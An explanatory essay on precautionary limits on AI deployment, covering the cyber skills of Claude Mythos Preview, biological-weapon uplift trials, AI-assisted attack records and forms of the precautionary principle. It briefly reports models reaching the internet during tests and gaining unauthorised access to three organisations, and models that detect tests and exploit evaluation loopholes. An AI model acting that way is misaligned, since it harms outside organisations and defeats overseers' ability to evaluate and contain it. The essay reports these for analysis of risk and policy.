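# Precautionary limits on AI deployment when the harm from a capability has not been measured

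## Capability, deployment level and harm response

A precautionary limit on AI deployment restricts how widely people may use an AI model, or what they may do with it. A developer or government imposes the limit because harm is possible, before anyone has shown or estimated that harm. Companies set several such limits during 2026, many on models that are good at breaking into computers. Because a limit also withholds the model's benefits, the case for it depends on how to act when the benefit is fairly clear but the size of the harm is unclear.

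A clear example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. The British government's AI Security Institute also found the model unusually skilled. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, states that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, a 32-step job that the institute estimates would take a person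 20 hours.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws. In its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's cyber skills and noted that its own safety policy had not required it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, described the worry more specifically, writing that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join these into complete attack chains. This is evidence of what the model can do, and Anthropic had much less evidence about the harm that could result. It wrote that the fallout "could be severe" if such capabilities spread, but neither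 it nor the institute estimated how many more attacks a general release would cause. Anthropic also warned that the present cost of cybercrime, which it put at around $500 billion a year, is hard to estimate.

### From capability to harm

Capability means what a model can do with the tools and effort that testers or users apply. The deployment level, x, is how widely the model is available and with what permissions. x = 0 means that nobody outside the developer can use it, and x = 1 means general release. The harm response is how the resulting harm depends on the capability and its deployment level. It resembles the dose-response curve in toxicology, which relates the amount of a substance to its effect.

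Several things have to happen between a capable model and a damaged victim. Somebody must have access to the model and must want to attack. That person must supply whatever the model lacks, such as a way into the network, money or patience. The target's defences must fail, and the break-in must then do damage of some size. A rough formula for the expected harm is

H(x) = N(x) · m · s · (1 − b) · D

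where N(x) is the number of people with access at level x, m is the share of them who attempt an attack, s is the chance that an attempt by such a person with such a model produces a working attack, b is the chance that defences stop it, and D is the average damage when they do not. Capability enters mainly through s. Marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools, is H(x) minus the damage that the same people would have done without the model.

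Model tests measure only a small part of this. The AI Security Institute's exercises provide evidence about s, but only for a model that testers had directed at a target and connected to its network. They don't measure b, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The share m describes people, so it can't be measured by testing a model alone. Biology has a similar gap. Anthropic wrote that the step from measured help to real-world risk depends on hands-on laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and bottlenecks in acquisition, all of which remain hard to quantify. Researchers have measured parts of the chain, but the uncertainties in the other parts multiply. If the upper bounds on m, s, 1 − b and D are each ten times the lower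 bounds, the highest possible value of H is ten thousand times the lowest.

The formula is also too simple, because deployment changes its factors. A developer usually vets the first outsiders it admits, so m is small at low x and probably rises as access widens. Defenders gain access too, and each flaw they repair raises b. Project Glasswing is in effect a bet that defenders can make these repairs before access widens. Harm may therefore climb faster than the number of users over one range of deployment and fall over another.

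### Four states of knowledge

How much deployment is reasonable depends partly on how well anyone knows the harm response. Four states are worth separating, here with harm in arbitrary units:

| State of knowledge | What a decision-maker can say about harm at full deployment |
|---|---|
| Known response | It will be 30. |
| Known probabilities | It will be 30 with probability 0.1, and otherwise 0. |
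| Known bounds only | It lies between 0 and 30, and no evidence favours any probability within that range. |
| No credible bounds | It may be 0, and no evidence supports an upper limit. |

Aviation regulators nearly know the probabilities of failure, because they have long records of flights and failures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American rule under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The most advanced AI models have no such record. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), an estimate for a rare or novel catastrophe may suggest only a very broad plausible range. A decision-maker then has only bounds, and doesn't have even those if harm could arrive by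 a path that nobody has thought of. A harm response is unmeasured if it has only wide bounds or none.

Some decision theorists deny that knowing only the bounds is a separate state of knowledge. They argue that a person who has to choose can always settle on a probability, if only by considering which bets to accept, and should then act on it. Their opponents reply that such a number has no basis, and that two equally careful experts might defend 1% and 50%. The two sides disagree about how to act on limited evidence, and their arguments can't add to that evidence.

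More data of the same kind reduces only the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. The institute's result on the simulated network, three successes in ten attempts, is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A thousand attempts with the same proportion of successes would narrow that range to about 27% to 33%, because sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of attempts. But even a million attempts on an undefended network would not reveal the success rate against defended networks.

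The same is true of users. A year of records from bank security teams would show more and more precisely how those teams use a model, but nothing about how anonymous strangers would use it, because the developer has never given them access. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that many different harm responses fit everything observed so far but differ on what has not been observed. Telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as results from the test networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response that the institute plans to use.

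### Capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds

The direct way to set a limit is to decide how much risk is too much. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold. They suggest it could state that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. AI developers have instead mostly used capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require extra safeguards or restrictions.

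A developer can evaluate a capability much more reliably than a risk. AI has caused few incidents to learn from, so risk estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement, and the events that matter most are rare. No single party has all the relevant knowledge either. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious groups and society's weak points. A risk threshold also gives the company estimating the risk a motive to underestimate it.

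Koessler and colleagues would use both risk and capability thresholds. A regulator or company first states the risk it will accept, then models how a capability could lead to harm and uses that model to find the capability level at which risk would exceed the accepted level. Day-to-day decisions rest mainly on the capability threshold. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar procedure at Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Analysts look for capabilities that could serve as a proxy for severe harm, then test models for them. The researchers accept that this means preparing before there is clear evidence of the dangerous capabilities, which they call the evidence dilemma. They also acknowledge that testers can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

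A fixed capability threshold keeps harm within a fixed limit only if the number of attackers, their skill and the state of the defences stay within the range its designers assumed. Setting the threshold at the right level also requires some estimate of risk, which the developer had hoped to avoid making. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and have neglected how likely it is to do so. That can make a threshold too strict, for instance where attackers cannot access the model. It can also make a threshold too lenient, since the same threshold allows more harm if criminals become better organised.

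Few developers had committed to watching for such changes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring outside conditions, such as the abilities of attackers. No company defined its acceptable risk as a product of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. These scores concern written commitments, and a company may do more in practice.

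Anthropic has since moved some way towards stating risk directly. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to include Risk Reports that quantify risk across its deployed models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave its summary verdicts in words, rating catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". The four catastrophic risks in that summary do not include cyberattacks, although cyber skill was the main reason Anthropic kept the model from release.

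### What the minimum can be

Minimum deployment is the lowest level available, which varies by case. A developer can withhold a model even from its own staff. Anthropic did so briefly in February 2026, when it spent 24 hours checking whether an early Mythos Preview might damage internal systems before allowing widespread internal use. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company went further in November, pausing the general release of new frontier models and adopting a 14-day wait before using newly trained ones to research their successors.

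Harm can occur even at x = 0, when a model is used only internally. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists comparable disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Google between July and September 2026. The formula above omits such harm because it counts only what people with outside access do.

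Access for vetted users can be narrow or fairly broad. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments by early June. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers. Defense Access, for work such as analysing malware, is open to individuals and organisations and has no default cap on users. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation develop attacks for authorised tests. Specialized Access lets up to 25 users test systems such as power grids, and the US government is involved in every review.

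A developer can also release a model to everyone but block some uses. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to everyone, with a mechanism that reroutes some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to another model. Axios found that OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which vetted defenders get a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

These arrangements act on different steps between capability and harm. A small programme keeps N down, vetting lowers m, and blocking requests lowers s. They also give up different benefits. Internal use does almost nothing for outside defenders, whereas 50 well-chosen organisations with access can repair software that a great many people depend on. A single number for the deployment level, x, hides some of these differences. A public model with blocks has far more users than a vetted tier, but each user can do less with it, so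 which of the two has the lower x depends on the harm in question.

### A running example

Suppose that a developer can choose any deployment level x from 0 to 1. Full deployment yields a benefit of 10. Harm at full deployment is either 0 or 30, in the same units, and the developer does not know which. Benefit and harm are both proportional to the deployment level:

benefit = 10x

harm = 0 or 30x

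net result = 10x or −20x

Half deployment therefore produces either a net gain of 5 or a net loss of 10. These numbers don't describe an actual model. Assuming proportionality ignores the effects of vetting and repair, and assuming zero harm at x = 0 ignores accidents during testing. The example also treats the benefit as certain, which real benefits seldom are. It doesn't give a probability for the harmful case or specify whether the developer could learn more before choosing x, or only by choosing an x above zero.

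## What has been measured of the harm from AI capabilities

Researchers have studied the harm from AI capabilities in several ways, each covering only some of the steps between a model having a capability and someone being harmed. For biological weapons, most of the research concerns the chance that an attempt succeeds (s in the formula above). For cyberattacks, there are also records of real incidents, but they seldom show what a model contributed.

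| Kind of evidence | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model tests | What a model can do alone or with a skilled tester | Ordinary users, intent, active defences, damage |
| Planning trials | How good a plan people write with and without a model | Carrying out the plan, and everything after that |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people can carry out set tasks with and without a model | Obtaining materials, intent, evading detection, damage |
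| Expert forecasts | The whole path, by judgement | Direct observation |
| Attack and breach counts | Attacks that somebody noticed and reported | What would have happened without the model |

### Biology: planning trials

An uplift trial gives the same task to people with a model and to people without one, who usually have the internet, and compares the results. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the uplift ratio as

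U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model gave no help, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. Researchers cannot ethically run a trial of a real attack, so they use a safer substitute task. Performance on that task may be a poor predictor of performance in a real attack.

Early planning trials found no statistically significant benefit from language models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 exercise in which the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time).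 OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports a similar trial with 50 biologists holding doctorates and 50 students, in which half of the participants had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The average gains in accuracy and completeness were less than one point on a ten-point scale and were not statistically significant.

In 2025 Anthropic found a larger effect with Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% ± 13% on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63% ± 13%, a ratio of 2.53. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70.

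Based on its analysis of possible attackers, Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but the groups were very small. Dividing opposite ends of the two score ranges gives ratios from about 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). This range is cruder than a confidence interval, but it includes both thresholds, so the result doesn't establish which side of either one the model falls on. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out a need for stronger safeguards, and released the model with them as a precaution.

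The ratio also does not measure how often the plans would succeed. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. If none of the plans would have worked, both groups had a success rate of zero, even though one scored two and a half times as high. A better plan is probably easier to repair, and a determined person might repair it, but the trial did not measure how often that would happen.

In a later trial of people with more training, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus within 16 hours. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the protocol fail. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than six people with only the internet, but no one produced a complete protocol. Ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors.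 In an earlier trial, a group using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, perhaps because they had four days for the work and the later groups had three. With groups this small, such differences in conditions can affect the results as much as a new generation of model.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial for Amazon, with 527 participants who mostly had some college-level science. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 139 people in the biological part. Some participants wrote a plan with the internet alone, some wrote one with a model, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved a model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only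 the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and a retest found no result above the thresholds.

The finding of no material uplift in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because the Amazon researchers applied a strict statistical correction for multiple comparisons. This reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that avoiding missed effects should take priority, because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. A developer who claims a model is safe should also have to show that its effect lies below a stated bound, which is harder than failing to find a significant difference.

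Measured harm also depends on the comparison group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices spent five hours planning with either the company's new model, Beam, or the already available Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, although it had called the study statistically insignificant and one participant's result was a significant outlier. Comparing two models can't show how much either one helps, because both may help a great deal, but it does bear directly on marginal risk. Anthropic, by contrast, measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, so its results include the help that all later models already provide. Comparing each release only with its nearest rival has the opposite problem, because each increase may look small while the total keeps growing.

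### Biology: from the screen to the laboratory

The largest measured effects come from tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts without them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people more skilled at using them might have gained more.

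Laboratory work also requires manual skill and experience, and the evidence of uplift in these is weaker. Early laboratory studies were small. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people in two groups that found no evidence of uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well on basic procedures, which suggested to the company that hands-on knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had thought. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another pilot, in which employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with either an AI model or only the internet.

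The main laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The five tasks together modelled part of the process of making a virus. Half the participants had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models of three companies without their safety filters.

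Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

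Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. People with models also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with a model than without one. The models of that summer probably helped novices modestly. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

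The upper end of that range, 2.62, is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable, but the two figures refer to different things, because the laboratory figure is for a single task. If a real project needed five such tasks and the model's help with each were independent, a ratio of 1.42 per task would compound to 5.8 over the project. Over the trial's three core tasks it would compound to about 2.9, just above the upper limit of 2.62 for completing all three, so the trial is evidence against compounding at that rate. The trial can't exclude weaker compounding, such as a ratio of 1.3 per task, which would give 2.2 over three tasks and 3.7 over five. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

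The trial also does not cover the people who may benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Models have also improved since August 2025. Anthropic has said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

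### From an uplift ratio to expected harm

Even a reliable uplift ratio would leave most of the expected harm unknown. Suppose that people make A attempts a year at a biological attack, and that each attempt has a probability p of succeeding without the model. A model that multiplies this probability by U then causes

extra successes per year = A · p · (U − 1)

We use Hong and colleagues' range of 0.74 to 2.62 for U, generously assuming that it applies to real attacks. The ranges for A (1 to 100) and p (0.01% to 1%) are invented for illustration.

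| Uplift ratio | 1 attempt, p = 0.01% | 100 attempts, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | −0.000026 | −0.26 |
| 1.42 | 0.000042 | 0.42 |
| 2.62 | 0.000162 | 1.62 |

At the central estimate, a ratio of 1.42, the model causes one extra successful attack about every 24,000 years if attempts are rare and difficult, or one every two or three years if they are frequent and easier. At a ratio of 2.62, the worst case is more than three extra attacks every two years, nearly 40,000 times the lower central rate. At the bottom of the range, the model prevents attacks, which could happen if it gave confident but wrong advice.

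A larger trial would still leave a wide range of estimates. If it established that U was exactly 1.42, the highest possible figure would fall from 1.62 to 0.42, but that would still be 10,000 times the lowest. The remaining uncertainty comes from the number of attempts and their chance of success, which an uplift trial doesn't measure. Including the damage from each attack would widen the range further.

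The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. Trials can't test this, because the researchers assign the task. If a model doubled the number of people who try, by persuading more of them that an attack was feasible, successful attacks would double even at an uplift ratio of 1.

### Expert forecasts and risk models

Developers and researchers usually fill these gaps with expert judgement. Anthropic used a probabilistic model to estimate, from trial results, how often real attackers would complete the whole process with and without its AI model. It acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real uplift. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists some of the uncertain inputs, including the number of potential attackers and how long they would need access to a model. Anthropic withheld details of the attacks it had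 considered, to avoid encouraging them, so outsiders can't check how the thresholds of 2.8 and 5 would change under different assumptions.

In the worked example, the trial supplied only one of the three inputs, U. Between the smaller central figure and the worst case, the uncertainty in U accounts for a factor of about 4, and the assumed values of A and p account for a factor of 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, about 87% of the spread comes from A and p, which a real risk model would have to take mostly from expert judgement.

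Some figures that look more like measurements also depend on judgement. In the Amazon trial, technical experts and specialists in terrorist operations rated each plan's chance of success. For the biological plans written or revised with the model, the lowest panel averages were a 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6% chance of mass casualties. The researchers brought in another expert only when two ratings differed by 30 percentage points or more, so ratings could differ by much more than the final estimate without further review. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are projections, since nobody carried out the plans.

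*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest forecast. In late 2025, 272 experts answered questions in three rounds, and could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if organisations and governments continued as they were. For weapons and cyberattacks, they put the probability above 10% even if organisations adopted pragmatic precautions.

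That confidence interval mostly reflects disagreement within the panel. Questioning ten times as many similar experts would narrow it without adding evidence about harm. Saeri and colleagues accordingly say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It includes more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, so experts who gave similar probabilities may have been thinking of very different events. If Anthropic's estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime is right, losses of $100 billion spread over five years would be only 4% of what cybercrime already costs.

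Researchers can rarely check such judgements, but they could in the laboratory trial. Before the results were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Only 6.6% and 5.2% did, so the forecast for the model group was about five times too high. The predicted ratio of 2.25 still lies within the trial's confidence interval, so the forecasters may have been right about the relative effect while underestimating how difficult the work was. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science. The same tendency would make expert forecasts of biological risk too pessimistic, but one trial of novices is little basis for correcting a forecast about skilled attackers.

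### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so in principle researchers could count the attempts, see how well defences perform and measure the damage. But they mostly lack a way to tell how much a particular model contributes to any of these.

Developers' own tests mainly measure the model's skill. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests it published. These scores show that the capability is growing, but like the AI Security Institute's tests, they don't cover intent or active defences.

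Test results have become less dependable, even as measures of capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also describes growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with states use AI in real attacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' analyses of their own services. A company can see what an attacker asked its model to do, but often cannot see whether the attack succeeded, and it cannot see how people use models that they run on their own computers.

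Records from autumn 2026 come closer to measuring harm. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

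Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from fewer than 7. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

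AI has probably made cyberattacks more common, since three agencies in different countries describe a rise over roughly the same months. How much AI has contributed is much less certain. Reports of breaches can increase without more attacks if organisations look harder for them or if one weakness at a supplier affects many customers at once. Some of the attackers would also have struck anyway with older tools.

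Suppose, with invented numbers, that break-ins of the kind that AI makes easier rose eightfold while reports of other security breaches rose fourfold over the same weeks. If general changes in reporting explain the fourfold rise, only a doubling is left for AI to explain. Such comparisons would be far more informative than a single total before and after a model's release.

Attributing the rise to one model is even harder, because developers released several capable models during those months. The British agency's account points to cheap open models and resold access. If attackers relied mainly on these, a tighter limit on one company's most capable model would have prevented few of the attacks. But the figures don't show that such limits are useless, because a general release of the restricted models might have made the rise larger. A flat count would be equally hard to interpret, because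 defenders also use models to find and repair flaws, which could hide a substantial increase in attempts.

### What is bounded, and what could still be measured

The evidence bounds a few parts of the harm response. Novices using the models of mid-2025 are unlikely to have an uplift ratio above about 2.6 on a typical laboratory task of the kind tested. On computer-based biology problems, the ratio for novices was probably between 2.6 and 6.9. For cyberattacks, the autumn records make it hard to maintain that AI adds no harm, but the British agency's account suggests that well-run defences still stop most of the attacks the agency has seen.

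No comparable bounds exist for skilled people doing laboratory work with current models, for the number of people who would attempt a biological attack, or for the effect of wider access on that number. Researchers have therefore measured only some parts of the harm response for biological weapons. They have not measured the harm response for any particular model with strong cyber skills, even though cyberattacks in general leave extensive records.

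Several of the missing measurements would not require wider deployment. The most obvious is a larger laboratory trial that uses current models and includes participants with some training in biology. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a trial with a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate would need about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Since participants would use the model under supervision, the developer would not have to release it. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to enlarge the evaluations that involve people and to commission independent risk assessments.

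Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers test whether performance on one safe substitute task predicts performance on other, similar tasks before drawing conclusions about dangerous ones. They also suggest estimating how uplift rises with a model's scores on standard tests. Developers could then forecast uplift for a new model and repeat the expensive human trial only when the forecast is worrying.

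For cyberattacks, the uplift design would work on isolated networks with active defenders. People of different skill levels could attack the same network with and without a restricted model, to estimate s and b, the chance that defences stop an attack. Regulators could learn more from real incidents by investigating a random sample of reported breaches in detail and recording when the attacker got in, what kind of flaw was involved and which AI tools left traces.

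The number of attempts is the hardest quantity to estimate. Records of past plots give some idea of how many people have tried to use biological weapons, and intelligence agencies presumably know of others. Gupta and colleagues used such historical cases to set their thresholds for a plan's chance of success. But the people in those cases did not have capable models when they decided to try, so a larger sample of past cases would not show how many more people would try with one.

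## The argument for minimum deployment, premise by premise

A developer may know what its model can do without being able to estimate how many people would attack with it, or how much damage they would do. It still has to choose a deployment level. The case for choosing the lowest one rests on four premises:

1. The capability could plausibly cause severe harm.
2. Nobody can estimate the harm response.
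3. When nobody can estimate it, the worst plausible outcome should govern the choice.
4. Minimum deployment avoids that outcome at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises hold, the developer should deploy at the minimum. In the running example, the worst result at any level x is a net loss of 20x, so only x = 0 rules out a loss. Choosing x = 0 also means giving up a gain of up to 10, which may turn out to have been unnecessary.

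For the argument to hold, the fourth premise must include the claim that no wider level of deployment avoids the worst outcome equally well. Suppose vetting made access harmless up to x = 0.2, even in the worst case. Stopping at zero would then give up a benefit of 2 without preventing any harm.

### Weak and strong precaution

The argument belongs to a family of rules that philosophers and lawyers call precautionary principles. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) dates the idea's first major appearance in a treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version to control pollution. *Precautions & nature* (Sunstein, 2008) reports at least twenty incompatible definitions.

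The best-known weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under it, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks no reasonable person could object to this. Turner and Hartzell point out that it requires very little, because someone who takes no precautions still complies as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as the reason. A developer could release a dangerous model, argue that the benefits were worth it, and still comply with the Rio wording.

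The weak version does rule out one common argument, that a developer may release a model because nobody has yet shown that it causes harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators in the past often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because scientists had not yet proved the causal link. By the time scientists had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

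Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require action. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference agreed on a statement calling for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The statement also placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

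A demand for precautionary measures doesn't by itself lead to minimum deployment, because there are many kinds of precaution. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the harm that occurs and repairing it afterwards. An AI developer could withhold its model, vet the users, give defenders a head start or set up a compensation fund. All four are precautions, but only withholding the model keeps deployment at zero.

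| Form of the principle | What it requires | Deployment level that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures | Any level that the developer defends on other grounds |
| Wingspread, on action | Take some precaution | Any level that comes with a precaution |
| Wingspread, on proof | Show that the activity is safe first | The minimum, until the developer has shown it |
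| Restriction of plausible catastrophes | Phase out or significantly restrict the activity | The minimum, or a level near it |

The wording in the last row comes from a version discussed by the philosopher Daniel Steel, which applies wherever a scientifically plausible mechanism could lead from an activity to a catastrophe. Even a strict rule can permit more than the minimum deployment. The philosopher Martin Peterson once formulated a version that rules out every option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than a fixed limit. If the limit in the running example were a net loss of 5, this rule would exclude all levels above x = 0.25 and let the developer choose among the rest.

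### What makes a harm plausible enough

Almost any capability could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. A better translation model might help two terrorist cells with no common language plan an attack, and a model that writes moving speeches might help a demagogue start a war. If a conceivable path to disaster were enough reason to withhold a capability, developers would have to withhold nearly all of them.

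The philosopher Neil Manson found a further problem, which Turner and Hartzell explain by comparing it to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief is reason enough to believe in God. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. The same objection applies to precautions, because one can always imagine a catastrophe that a precaution would cause. For example, a withheld model might have found the flaw that a hostile state later uses to shut down hospitals. A principle triggered by mere possibility would therefore count against both withholding the model and releasing it.

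Defenders of precaution respond by requiring some minimum of evidence. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that scholars on all sides seem to accept such a requirement, and explains how to combine it with another common idea, that a greater harm needs less evidence to justify precaution. A threat must first meet the minimum, however large the harm would be. After that, the greater the harm, the less further evidence is needed. Without that minimum, a sufficiently terrible story would justify any restriction. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G telephone networks damage health, which doesn't meet the minimum because it seems to have no credible scientific basis.

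The minimum amount of evidence is hard to set. Turner and Hartzell observe that a very low standard makes every risky activity a threat, while a very high one makes the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was invented for. For AI, a workable standard would be based on whether each step between the capability and the damage has happened before or been demonstrated by testers.

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills pass this test. Testers have demonstrated the early steps, criminals attack real networks every day, and attackers have often beaten active defences with weaker tools. The translation example fails because there is no sign that language barriers prevent such attacks. Biological weapons are a harder case because the uplift trials give direct evidence about only some steps on the path to an attack, and the argument about the others rests mainly on expert judgement.

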